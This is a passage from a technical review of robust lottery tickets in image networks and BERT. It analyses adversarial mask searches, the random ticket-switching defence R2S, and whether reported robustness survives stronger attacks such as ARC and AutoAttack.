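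Pruning helped more when there was little downstream data. With 10% or 1% of the training images, tickets from the adversarially pretrained network outperformed their dense parent by up to 22.53 points of natural accuracy and 8.97 points of robust accuracy across all datasets and sparsities.

### Robust tickets as a route to natural accuracy

Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Tickets Can Transfer Better*, asked whether adversarial pretraining also helps someone who cares only about clean images. They call any ticket from an adversarially pretrained network robust, whatever its accuracy under attack on the new task. They drew tickets from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet with PGD or naturally, in three ways:

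- One-shot pruning deletes the smallest pretrained weights, and natural training on the new task then updates the others.
- Adversarial iterative pruning minimizes the loss on attacked images between pruning rounds, either on ImageNet or on the new task, and training again follows.
- Learned masks use the same straight-through search as edge-popup, but they minimize the loss on clean images of the new task, and the pretrained weights never change.

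Tickets from the adversarially pretrained networks generally had higher natural accuracy than natural tickets. With one-shot pruning on CIFAR-100, the advantage was 1.95 points for ResNet-50 at 70% sparsity and 2.38 points for ResNet-18 at 99%. When training updated only a new final layer, the advantage for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 exceeded 11.75 points at sparsities up to 92%. With iterative pruning on CIFAR-100, however, natural tickets from ResNet-50 were better above 95% sparsity. Across 12 tasks, robust tickets were better on seven, tied on three and worse on two, and they did best where the images differed most from ImageNet.

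The learned masks are closely related to RTTs. Here, masks from the adversarially pretrained network transferred better than masks from the naturally pretrained one. This does not contradict the failed transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, because Fu, Yuan and colleagues compared two kinds of pretrained weights on clean images, whereas the earlier experiment compared pretrained weights with random ones under attack.

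The paper also reports robust accuracies for tickets found by adversarial and ordinary iterative pruning. At 89.26% sparsity, the robust ResNet-50 ticket had 95.72% natural and 55.32% robust accuracy, and the natural ticket had 95.77% and 30.79%. For ResNet-18, the robust ticket had 95.31% and 47.69%, and the natural ticket had 94.74% and 19.90%. The paper does not name the attack or its strength, but it must have been much weaker than PGD-20 at ε = 8, because naturally trained networks have almost no robust accuracy under that attack. The robust tickets may still be more robust than the natural ones under a stronger attack, but the percentages are not comparable with those for RSTs or double-win tickets.

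### How attacks on text differ from attacks on images

Language models need a different definition of a small change, because no single number like ε describes which versions of a sentence are allowed. An attacker can make a pixel 3% brighter, using the gradient to decide whether to do so, but cannot move a word 3% of the way from "good" to "decent". The attacker has to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with, while keeping the meaning the same for a human reader. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten acceptable substitutes, there are 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, versions of the sentence.

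Attacks therefore rely on heuristics. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the classifier and replaces them with synonyms until the label changes. BERT-Attack uses a language model to propose fluent replacements. TextBugger also misspells words. Robust accuracy is the share of texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. These attacks query the model repeatedly, so hidden gradients do not stop them as they would PGD. But they try only a tiny fraction of the possible substitutions, so a stronger search could find adversarial texts that they miss.

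The queries also make such attacks too slow to run for every batch of training. TextFooler needed an average of 1,210 queries per text against an ordinary model on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. Mask searches for text instead attack the embeddings, the vectors of numbers into which the network converts each word. Embeddings are continuous, so the attack can follow the gradient:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\Big(\delta+\eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big),\qquad g=\nabla_x L(\theta\odot m,\;x+\delta,\;y)$$

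Here x is the embeddings of the text and η is the length of each step. The update uses the full direction of the gradient instead of only its signs. The perturbed vectors normally don't correspond to real words, so the search protects the network against a different kind of attack from the one used in the evaluation.

### Robust tickets in BERT

Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, searched for robust tickets in BERT, a language model pretrained on unlabelled text. They first fine-tuned BERT on a classification task and fixed the weights. Each weight then got a random gate,

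$$s=\sigma\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(\log\tfrac{u}{1-u}+\log\alpha\big)\Big),\qquad m=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s-0.1)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, u is a random number between 0 and 1, β controls how sharply the gate switches, and the search learns α. The stretch by 1.2 lets the gate reach exactly 0 (for s below about 0.08) and exactly 1 (for s above about 0.92), while gradients still reach α in between. The search minimizes the loss under the embedding attack plus a penalty on the probability that the gates are open.

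After 20 epochs, Zheng and colleagues keep the weights with the highest α, reset them to their values from before fine-tuning, and train them normally on the task. They use no attack in this final stage, so any robustness beyond that of ordinary BERT must come from the mask.

On IMDB, the robust ticket at 20% sparsity reached 93.8% natural accuracy and 55.6% robust accuracy under TextFooler. Ordinary fine-tuned BERT reached 94.1% and 12.2%, and a ticket from magnitude pruning without attacks reached 94.0% and 7.2%. When the mask search for the robust ticket left out the attack, accuracy under TextFooler fell to 5.4%, and natural accuracy was 93.4%. In the double-win experiments, however, attacks during the mask search made no difference, because the tickets were later adversarially trained on the downstream task, which could make them robust.

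The mask works only together with the pretrained weights. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the ticket's weights with random ones before fine-tuning, robust accuracy on IMDB fell to 0.2% and natural accuracy to 87.9%. This is unsurprising because random weights discard everything BERT learned in pretraining, so a second control is more informative. They kept all of BERT's connections but gave random starting values to the weights that the mask would have removed. On SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, this network reached 91.9% natural and 27.5% robust accuracy after ten epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 90.9% and 26.7% for the ticket at 30% sparsity. On that task, sparsity added nothing beyond the effect of erasing those weights' pretrained values. On IMDB, the same control reached only 18.6% robust accuracy, compared with the ticket's 55.6%.

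### Finding the ticket early

The mask search of Zheng and colleagues takes longer than the adversarial training it might replace. It also removes individual weights, which does not speed up ordinary processors. Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, addressed both problems with a method called EarlyRobust. It removes whole attention heads, the units with which BERT relates words to one another, and whole neurons in the layers between them. Each head and neuron gets an importance coefficient c that multiplies its output, and the search trains the coefficients and the weights together:

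$$\min_{\theta,c}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,c,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]+\lambda_H\|c_H\|_1+\lambda_F\|c_F\|_1$$

The last two terms push the coefficients of the heads (H) and neurons (F) towards zero. As in Robust Bird, the search stops once the mask stops changing. Xi and colleagues compare masks every 0.05 epochs and end the search when the difference has stayed below 0.1 five times in a row, which typically happens after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs. They then remove a sixth of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, reset the weights to their pretrained values and fine-tune for ten epochs without attacks.

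They also reran the earlier methods, so the results can be compared under equal conditions. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training on embeddings that needs less compute, and InfoBERT adds penalties from information theory. The table lists natural accuracy, then robust accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent. AG News is a set of news articles sorted by topic.

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | Training speed relative to PGD |
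|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.05 / 11.8 | 92.2 / 17.9 | 94.6 / 28.6 | 6.8 to 10.1 times |
| PGD | 93.2 / 30.2 | 93.2 / 18.1 | 95.0 / 36.8 | 1 |
| FreeLB | 93.2 / 35.0 | 91.7 / 29.4 | 95.0 / 34.8 | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| InfoBERT | 93.3 / 49.6 | 92.4 / 18.3 | 94.5 / 33.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 times |
| Tickets of Zheng and colleagues | 91.8 / 58.6 | 90.9 / 28.6 | 94.9 / 35.2 | 0.4 times |
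| EarlyRobust | 91.8 / 63.8 | 92.8 / 28.8 | 94.4 / 41.0 | 7.0 to 13.7 times |

EarlyRobust trains faster than ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network because the search is short and the pruned network is smaller. It has the highest robust accuracy on IMDB and AG News under TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Under TextBugger, however, PGD does better on AG News (56.4% against 50.0%), and FreeLB does better on SST-2 (49.7% against 46.3%).

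The tickets of Zheng and colleagues did less well in the rerun by Xi and colleagues. Under TextFooler on IMDB, their lead over InfoBERT shrank from 23 points to nine, and on AG News they fell slightly below PGD. Much of the change came from stronger baselines. Ordinary BERT's robust accuracy on AG News, for example, was 14.9% in the first paper and 28.6% in the second. The groups share several members, but the first fine-tuned for three epochs and the second for ten. Zheng and colleagues also chose the sparsity between 10% and 90% that made their tickets most robust, then used it for the magnitude-pruned tickets too, instead of the sparsity that was best for those. Xi and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 500 texts for IMDB and AG News, which adds an uncertainty of about two points to each figure.

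On IMDB, when Xi and colleagues removed the same share of heads and neurons from every layer, natural accuracy was 91.5% and robust accuracy was 1.2%. When they instead ranked heads and neurons across the whole network, natural accuracy was 91.7% and robust accuracy was 63.8%. They infer that layers differ in how much they contribute to robustness, which agrees with the results on bottleneck layers in image networks. But a gain of about 63 points is very large for a change that barely alters natural accuracy, so it needs a closer look. One untested possibility is that some of these networks give nearly the same confidence score whichever word the attacker changes. TextFooler uses changes in that score to find important words, so it could fail against such a network even if a successful substitution existed. A simple check would be to test each ticket on adversarial texts generated against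 another.

These tickets are also much less sparse than those in image networks. Zheng and colleagues found their best ones at 20% to 40% sparsity, and Xi and colleagues report that pruning much further sharply reduces robustness.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that larger pretrained language models contain many sparse subnetworks suitable for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. It also reports that choosing parameters at random reliably finds such a subnetwork if enough are chosen. These findings concern how well the subnetworks learn a task, which was a poor guide to robustness in BERT. On IMDB, random tickets with the same structure as EarlyRobust's had 91.1% natural accuracy, within a percentage point of the searched ticket, but only 6.2% robust accuracy under TextFooler.

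## Switching at random between robust tickets

A random network contains many robust tickets, and a defence can use several of them. Fu and colleagues propose Random RST Switch (R2S), which picks a ticket at random for each image. Attackers can't know which ticket R2S will pick, so an image perturbed to fool one ticket may be classified by another. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, R2S reached 77.49% natural accuracy and 63.93% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8, compared with 81.73% and 50.19% for the dense adversarially trained network. The lead in robust accuracy shrinks considerably when the attacker accounts for the switching.

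### Attacks on one ticket often fail on another

R2S relies on adversarial examples transferring poorly between tickets. Fu and colleagues built examples against one network and tested them on another. The table shows how a ResNet-18 ticket with 20% of its weights performed on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

| Network that the attacker used to build the perturbations | Accuracy of the 20% ticket (%) |
|---|---|
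| None (clean images) | 79.30 |
| Dense, naturally trained | 79.22 |
| Another 20% ticket, from different random weights | 68.22 |
| Dense, adversarially trained | 66.78 |
| The ticket itself | 48.11 |

A direct attack lowers the ticket's accuracy by 31 points, while adversarial examples made for another ticket lower it by 11, so about a third of the damage carries over. Fu and colleagues found similarly poor transfer between tickets with different remaining ratios in the same random network, and R2S uses tickets of this kind.

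Adversarial examples made for the dense adversarially trained network transfer about as poorly as those made for another ticket. Poor transfer therefore does not seem to depend on sparsity or random weights, so switching between separately trained dense networks should work similarly. Results for such mixtures are useful evidence about R2S.

### The procedure and the source of the gain

R2S works as follows:

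1. Run the adversarial mask search six times in the same random network, with remaining ratios of 5%, 7%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%.
2. Store the six masks and one copy of the random weights.
3. For each image, draw one of the six masks at random and classify the image with that ticket.

In the main test, the attacker also draws one of the six tickets at random and runs PGD-20 against it. Attacker and defender hold the same ticket one time in six. Suppose a ticket's robust accuracy is 50% when the two draws match and 66.5% when they do not. The expected robust accuracy is then

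$$\tfrac16\times 50\%+\tfrac56\times 66.5\%\approx 63.8\%$$

which is close to the reported 63.93%. The two inputs are illustrative, but they are in line with the transfer results. They also predict how the result should change with the number of tickets, which Fu and colleagues varied in a separate experiment.

| Remaining ratios of the tickets | Chance of a match | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, reported (%) | Robust accuracy, predicted (%) |
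|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, 5%, 7%, 10% | 1 in 4 | 75.34 | 61.03 | 62.4 |
| 7%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% | 1 in 5 | 78.06 | 63.60 | 63.2 |
| 5%, 7%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% | 1 in 6 | 77.49 | 63.93 | 63.8 |
| 3%, 5%, 7%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% | 1 in 7 | 76.56 | 64.02 | 64.1 |

The predictions are within half a point except in the first row, where all the tickets are very sparse and less accurate. So the gain comes almost entirely from mismatched draws, and no individual ticket has become more robust. Each additional ticket helps less, because robust accuracy can't rise above the 66.5% accuracy on mismatched draws.

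Switching also raised robust accuracy and lowered natural accuracy in other settings. With seven tickets, WideResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 reached 67.86% robust accuracy, compared with 52.27% for the dense network, and its natural accuracy was 81.08%, compared with 85.93%. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 reached 40.43% robust accuracy, compared with 26.94% for the dense network, and its natural accuracy was 50.85%, compared with 56.88%. Switching between adversarial RTTs gave gains of about the same size.

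### Why the main test favours the defender

For a randomized classifier, robust accuracy is an average over the defender's draw. The attacker has to commit to a perturbation before the draw but may choose the best one for the whole mixture. If fᵢ is the classifier that uses ticket i, the quantity to measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac16\sum_{i=1}^{6}\mathbf 1\{f_i(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

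where the indicator **1** is 1 if the ticket is right and 0 if it is wrong. The main test replaces the minimum with an average over six particular perturbations, one per ticket. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so this test can only overestimate robustness.

Fu and colleagues defend the test on three grounds. An attacker who used a ticket outside the set would do worse, a defender could respond to a well-chosen attack ticket by drawing the more robust tickets more often, and the six tickets are about equally good for building attacks. All three arguments concern which ticket the attacker picks, but an attacker who has the weights and all the masks does not need to pick a single ticket.

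For example, suppose there are three tickets and the attacker has built a perturbation for each. The first perturbation fools only ticket 1, the second fools all three, and the third fools only ticket 3. If the attacker submits one at random, it succeeds with probability (1/3 + 1 + 1/3)/3, or about 56%. If the attacker first tries all three on a private copy of the tickets, they will submit the second and always succeed. This takes only a few more forward passes and no new attack method.

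Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved when switching between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each classifier fail. Let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but no single perturbation fools both. Choosing between them with equal probability gives a failure rate of

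$$\tfrac12\,(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$$

which is lower than both η₁ and η₂ exactly when P > |η₁ − η₂|. If both classifiers fail on 50% of images and P is 20%, the mixture fails on 40%. If P is zero, switching between them gains nothing.

Transfer tests overestimate P because they show only that the perturbation PGD found for one ticket does not fool another. Some other perturbation may fool both. Transfer tests are evidence of diversity between tickets only to the extent that a direct search for a shared perturbation fails.

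Dbouk and Shanbhag also proved that a mixture is never less robust than its least robust member. Every ticket in R2S has some robustness of its own, so R2S must have some too. At best, a mixture of six equally robust classifiers could fail a sixth as often as each does alone, so the theory allows anything from no gain to a very large one.

### Attacks on all the tickets at once

Fu and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks. One uses expectation over transformation, a standard technique against randomized defences that follows the average gradient over the defence's random choices. With only six tickets, an attacker can compute this average exactly:

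$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac16\sum_{i=1}^{6}\nabla_x L(\theta\odot m_i,\;x+\delta,\;y)\Big)\Big)$$

The other attack targets the tickets jointly as an ensemble. Both attacks lowered the robust accuracy of R2S, as did AutoAttack. Natural accuracy is still 77.49% for R2S and 81.73% for the dense network.

| Attack on R2S (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ε = 8) | R2S, robust accuracy (%) | Dense network, robust accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
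|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 on a randomly drawn ticket | 63.93 | 50.19 (PGD-20) | 13.7 |
| Ensemble attack | 59.05 | 50.19 (PGD-20) | 8.9 |
| Expectation over transformation | 57.59 | 50.19 (PGD-20) | 7.4 |
| AutoAttack | 51.92 | 46.39 (AutoAttack) | 5.5 |

Expectation over transformation removes almost half of the gain, leaving 7.4 points. That would be a substantial improvement if this were the strongest available attack, but averaging the gradients can fail badly.

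For example, two linear classifiers might have weights (1, −0.6) and (−0.6, 1), with each correct when its output is positive. Both output 0.1 on a clean input, and the attacker may change each entry by up to 0.1. The perturbation (−0.1, +0.1) lowers the first output by 0.16, to −0.06, so it fools the first classifier. By symmetry, (+0.1, −0.1) fools the second. Either perturbation makes the mixture wrong half the time. The average of the two weight vectors is (0.2, 0.2), so an attack that follows the averaged gradient chooses (−0.1, −0.1), which lowers each output by only 0.04 and fools neither classifier. Accuracy measured with this attack is 100%, although the true value is 50%. More steps or new starting points would not help, because the averaged gradient points the same way everywhere in the allowed region.

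*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) described this problem two years before R2S, noting that an attack on the average of several classifiers may be arbitrarily ineffective. It also proved that finding the best attack is computationally hard in general, even for linear classifiers. That result applies only when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data, so it gives no reason to think that six tickets are too many to attack.

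*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) analysed the averaged attack and introduced an alternative called ARC. At each step, ARC goes through the classifiers one at a time, approximating each by a linear one. It finds the shortest way across that classifier's decision boundary and adds a step in that direction to the current perturbation, keeping the step only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. The paper proved that, for mixtures of two-class linear classifiers that all classify the clean input correctly, ARC finds a perturbation that fools at least one classifier whenever one exists. In the example above, ARC would find the perturbation that gives the 50% figure.

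They used ARC to break an earlier defence that Pinot and colleagues proposed in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). This defence switches between an adversarially trained network and a second network trained naturally on adversarial examples for the first. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, both the mixture and the single adversarially trained network had about 76% natural accuracy. The mixture's robust accuracy was 61.10% under the averaged attack, compared with 45.66% for the single network under PGD. ARC reduced the mixture's robust accuracy to 40.71%. Random restarts did not improve the averaged attack, and averaging the networks' outputs instead of their losses made little difference.

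Another of their tests shows that poor transfer can make a random mixture of networks look much more robust than it is. They took three networks from a training method designed to prevent attacks on one network from working on another. Each classified about 87% of images correctly when the attack targeted one of the others, but almost none when it targeted the network itself. A test like the main one for R2S would give a mixture of the three about 58% robust accuracy, since the network attacked and the network used to classify the image would be the same one time in three. Under ARC, the mixture's robust accuracy was 14.88%.

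R2S should be much more robust than either of these mixtures because each of its tickets is robust on its own. The closest comparison is a mixture of dense networks adversarially trained from different random weights. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) tested four such ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Natural accuracy was 80.99% for the mixture and 80.96% for one network. The mixture's robust accuracy was 54.50% under an averaged attack but 51.43% under a strengthened version of ARC, so the averaged attack overestimated it by about three points. One network had 48.72% robust accuracy, so the real gain from switching was 2.7 points.

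If ARC had the same effect on R2S, R2S's robust accuracy would fall from 57.59% to about 54.5%. The dense baseline would also fall somewhat, since ARC is slightly stronger than PGD against single networks. R2S's gain therefore seems more likely to be a few points than the 13.7 measured in the main test. R2S might still do better under ARC than the dense mixture, because it has six members with different sparsities. Running ARC on the six tickets would resolve most of this uncertainty.

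### What the AutoAttack figure measures

R2S leads by 5.5 points under AutoAttack, but it is unclear what this number represents. The official code has a version for randomized networks, which averages gradients over repeated runs, and a standard version for deterministic ones. Fu and colleagues say they used the official implementation with default settings, which suggests they ran the standard version.

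The 51.92% accuracy under AutoAttack is also hard to reconcile with the main test. Single tickets with 5% to 30% of their weights average about 45% under AutoAttack. If the attacker had run it on one randomly drawn ticket, the overall result would require about 53% accuracy when the model uses a different ticket, compared with about 67% under PGD-20. AutoAttack's examples would have to transfer between tickets far better than PGD's, and there is no obvious reason they would.

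Fu and colleagues may instead have run AutoAttack on the switching network itself, so that every query met a newly drawn ticket. The attack's gradients would then come from a different ticket at each step, weakening the attack and overstating R2S's robustness. But the test could also understate it, because a single unlucky draw in any of AutoAttack's four attacks could count against R2S even if most tickets classify the same image correctly. RobustBench avoids such problems by excluding randomized defences. Its rules, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, require a fully deterministic forward pass because randomness often makes gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

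### An attacker who can try again

All the figures so far assume that the attacker has one attempt per image. Many real systems allow more, such as a login check or an upload filter. If a perturbation fools just one of the six tickets, it succeeds with probability 1/6 on the first attempt. R2S draws again each time, so the probability of at least one success in t attempts is

$$1-\left(\tfrac56\right)^t$$

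This is 52% after four attempts and 91% after thirteen. The attacker doesn't need to change the image or learn anything from the failures.

Against a persistent attacker, R2S is safe only on images for which no perturbation fools any of the tickets. The ticket with 20% of the weights has 48.11% robust accuracy under PGD-20, so an attacker who targets that ticket and keeps resubmitting will eventually reduce R2S's robust accuracy to 48.11% or less, below the dense network's 50.19%. Choosing the weakest ticket for each image would reduce it further. Adding tickets helps R2S in the single-attempt test but makes it more vulnerable to an attacker with enough attempts.

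*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about randomized defences in general. It recommends avoiding randomness where possible and, where a defence does use it, also testing a deterministic counterpart. For R2S, the obvious deterministic counterpart averages the outputs of all six tickets, which takes six times the computation. A defender could also pick one ticket at random for each device and keep it fixed. Resubmitting an image to the same device would then achieve nothing, but an attacker who worked out which ticket the device used could attack that ticket directly.

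### The case for switching

The main practical argument for R2S is that it saves storage. An ordinary mixture of six ResNet-18s needs six sets of weights, about 270 megabytes at 32 bits per weight. R2S needs only a seed and six masks, which take up 8.4 megabytes, or about 4.7 with ideal compression. Even without compression, this is less than a fifth of the 45 megabytes needed for a single dense network.

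Switching also takes little computation at inference, since only one ticket runs per image. The six tickets keep 14.5% of the weights on average, which would save most of the arithmetic on hardware that can skip removed weights. However, the six searches take about 24 times as many gradient computations as Wong and colleagues used to train a dense ResNet-18 with the same attack.

With dense networks, a mixture can be modestly more robust than a single network while still running only one network per image. Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, trains each new network on attacks against the whole mixture so far. A mixture of four ResNet-18s trained this way reached 83.54% natural and 52.13% robust accuracy under ARC, compared with 80.96% and 48.72% for one network. A conventional ensemble, which runs all four of its networks on every image, reached 85.07% and 52.15%. The mixture therefore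 had almost the same robust accuracy with a quarter of the computation, but its natural accuracy was 1.5 points lower.

The same idea could improve R2S. Fu and colleagues searched for each ticket separately, so the search does nothing to keep two tickets from sharing an adversarial example. The search for each new mask could instead use attacks on all the tickets found so far, which would target those shared examples directly without adding storage.

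## Whether the robustness survives strong attacks

R2S lost much of its advantage when the attacker accounted for the switching. A single ticket involves no random switching, but its measured robust accuracy could still be too high if PGD-20 works badly on sparse networks. Fu and colleagues tried several other attacks on their tickets, and two other groups reran the search and tested the resulting tickets with AutoAttack. These tests suggest that the robustness is real, although PGD-20 overstates the robust accuracy of some tickets by a few points.

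### Signs of gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five kinds of result that suggest a defence is masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack is strictly stronger, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks, which do not use the network's weights, succeed more often than white-box attacks.
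- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images. At ε = 128, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.
- Random sampling within the allowed region finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed. The paper suggests trying at least 100,000 points.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

The paper found none of these problems in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, whose network kept 47% accuracy at about ε = 8. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that gradient masking can occur without any of the five signs, which researchers had begun to treat as a sufficient test of whether a defence is sound.

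*Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* reports enough to make two of these checks on single tickets, the comparison with black-box attacks and the effect of a larger ε. The table shows its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. CW-Inf is a gradient attack that tries to give a wrong class the highest score. Bandits is a black-box attack that uses only the network's outputs to estimate a useful direction for changing the input.

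| | Dense, adversarially trained | Ticket, 5% remaining | Ticket, 20% remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 81.73 | about 74.6 | 79.30 |
| AutoAttack, ε = 8 | 46.39 | 45.75 | 42.55 |
| CW-Inf, ε = 8 | 48.99 | 48.07 | 45.03 |
| Bandits, ε = 8 | 66.99 | 61.18 | 65.47 |
| Examples transferred from the dense network | – | 62.01 | 66.78 |
| Examples transferred from another ticket of the same sparsity | – | 64.78 | 68.22 |
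| AutoAttack, ε = 12 | 41.13 | 41.43 | 37.97 |

For R2S, Fu and colleagues report an average natural accuracy of 77.49% across six tickets and 78.06% without the 5% ticket, so the 5% ticket's natural accuracy must be about 74.6%.

White-box attacks reduce accuracy the most, as expected. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, so its result alone does not show that gradients were useful. CW-Inf gives a cleaner comparison because it relies on gradients, and it leaves the 5% ticket 13 points less accurate than Bandits does. Under Bandits, the ticket is less accurate than the dense network because its natural accuracy is lower, and both networks keep 82% of their natural accuracy.

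Fu and colleagues do not report results for a one-step attack, an unlimited attack or random sampling on their finished tickets. All three would be easy to run, and the one-step attack needs only one gradient computation per image.

### What AutoAttack changes

The main ResNet-18 ticket, which keeps 20% of the dense network's weights, is 2.1 points less robust than the dense network under PGD-20 and 3.8 points less robust under AutoAttack. The tickets with 5%, 10% and 30% of the weights are all within 1.3 points of the dense network, so the 20% ticket is an unrepresentative example.

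The WideResNet-32 ticket with 10% of its weights seems to do much worse under AutoAttack, where its listed robust accuracy is 43.91%, 2.5 points below the dense ResNet-18. Under PGD-20 it was 1.1 points above the dense ResNet-18, which supported the claim that an untrained ticket can beat a trained network of similar size. The AutoAttack figure may be a misprint. The ticket's listed accuracy falls only 0.24 points, to 43.67%, when ε rises from 8 to 12, whereas the other WideResNet-32 tickets lose between three and six points. Its accuracy under CW-Inf is also in line with theirs. A value between about 47% and 50% at ε = 8 would fit the other results and put the ticket back ahead of the dense ResNet-18.

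The claim does not depend on that one figure. The WideResNet-32 ticket with 5% of its weights has a fifth as many weights as the dense ResNet-18, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 48.90%, 2.5 points higher. By the same calculation from the R2S averages, its natural accuracy is about 79.5%, two points lower than the dense ResNet-18's. With 20% of its weights, the WideResNet-32 ticket reaches 46.80% under AutoAttack, so it is about as robust as the trained ResNet-18.

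### A surprisingly flat curve

The effect of a larger ε is harder to interpret. The accuracy of the dense ResNet-18 falls from 81.73% at ε = 0 to 46.39% at ε = 8, an average of 4.4 points per unit of ε. Between ε = 8 and ε = 12 it falls by only 5.3 points, or 1.3 per unit. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about 29% at ε = 12 instead of 41.13%. It is odd for a robustness curve to flatten this much while the model still classifies almost half the images correctly, although any such curve must flatten eventually because accuracy cannot fall below zero.

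One possible explanation is that the two columns describe different networks. In their ImageNet experiments, Fu and colleagues trained or searched for a new network at each ε, and they may have done the same here. The two figures would then not show how one network's accuracy changes with attack strength, and the networks in the ε = 12 column would probably have lower natural accuracy too. Even so, the drop is small compared with the one on ImageNet, where doubling ε from 2 to 4 lowered the dense ResNet-18's robust accuracy by almost 12 points, although they trained it again for the stronger attack.

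An error in the attack settings could also limit the larger perturbations. Gradient masking is a less likely explanation, because the dense network shows the same pattern and nothing else suggests that ordinary adversarial training masks gradients. Bandits doesn't use the network's gradients, and the dense network's accuracy under this attack falls by only 2.8 points between the two values of ε.

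Fu and colleagues also ran PGD with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length (its L2 norm) instead of a limit per pixel, and the results raise a similar question. The table compares robust accuracy, in per cent, under this attack and under AutoAttack at ε = 8.

| Attack | ResNet-18, dense | ResNet-18 ticket, 20% | WideResNet-32, dense | WideResNet-32 ticket, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD, length 0.50 | 63.61 | 64.43 | 63.94 | 67.54 |
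| L2 PGD, length 1.71 | 40.85 | 44.35 | 36.55 | 45.21 |
| L2 PGD, length 2.00 | 39.04 | 42.51 | 34.66 | 43.51 |
| AutoAttack, ε = 8 | 46.39 | 42.55 | 49.66 | 46.80 |

They conclude that tickets overfit less than dense networks to the kind of attack used in training. The geometry of the two limits gives reason for caution. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing every one by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length

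$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

An L2 attack with a limit of 2.00 can use every perturbation available to AutoAttack at ε = 8, as well as many others, such as large changes to a few important pixels. A good L2 attack should therefore do clearly more damage. The L2 attack does 7 and 15 points more damage than AutoAttack to the dense networks, but the two results for the ResNet-18 ticket are almost identical.

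An L2 limit of 1.71 allows every L∞ perturbation up to about ε = 7.9, yet L2 PGD at that limit left the ResNet-18 ticket 1.8 points more accurate than AutoAttack did at ε = 8. The L2 attack therefore almost certainly missed adversarial examples within its limit. The tickets may still have some advantage against L2 attacks, but part of the measured advantage could come from PGD working less well on them. The drop in accuracy from PGD-20 to AutoAttack also suggests this, as it is 5.6 points for the 20% ticket and 3.8 for the dense network. An L2 version of AutoAttack would be a better test.

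Full robustness curves would also help. Piras and colleagues used the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label, to produce some for their 2024 benchmark. One run gives a distance for every image, and the robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images that are correctly classified and have a distance greater than ε. They tuned the attack separately for each network on 2,048 images, then ran it on the rest.

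The paper plots these curves for HYDRA, Flying Bird and HARP, which learns both how many weights to keep in each layer and which ones. HARP was the most robust at small ε, Flying Bird in a narrow range around 8, and HYDRA at larger values. The ranking at ε = 8 is therefore a poor guide to the ranking at other perturbation strengths. None of the three methods uses untrained weights, so these curves do not answer the question about Fu and colleagues' figures.

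### Why the mask search need not hide gradients

Edge-popup uses its straight-through estimator only to update the scores. An attacker differentiates the finished network with its mask fixed, so the gradient with respect to the input pixels is exact.

Weights of ±1 do not change this. A neuron that computes x₁ − x₃ has derivatives of 1, 0 and −1 with respect to its three inputs, and an attacker can follow these as easily as any others. If the network also rounded its intermediate signals to ±1, the gradient at the pixels would be zero almost everywhere, because rounding is flat almost everywhere. Attackers can get round even this with the straight-through estimator, which *Obfuscated Gradients* used against defences that process the image with a non-differentiable function before classifying it.

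A more serious concern is that the larger class scores from binary weights make gradients vanish for correctly classified inputs, where every attack starts. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack until the computer rounds it to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the correct class's score leads by a little over 100. The 16-fold increase in Liu and colleagues' example would turn a lead of 7 into 112. PGD on the cross-entropy loss could then leave the image unchanged, and the network would look robust.

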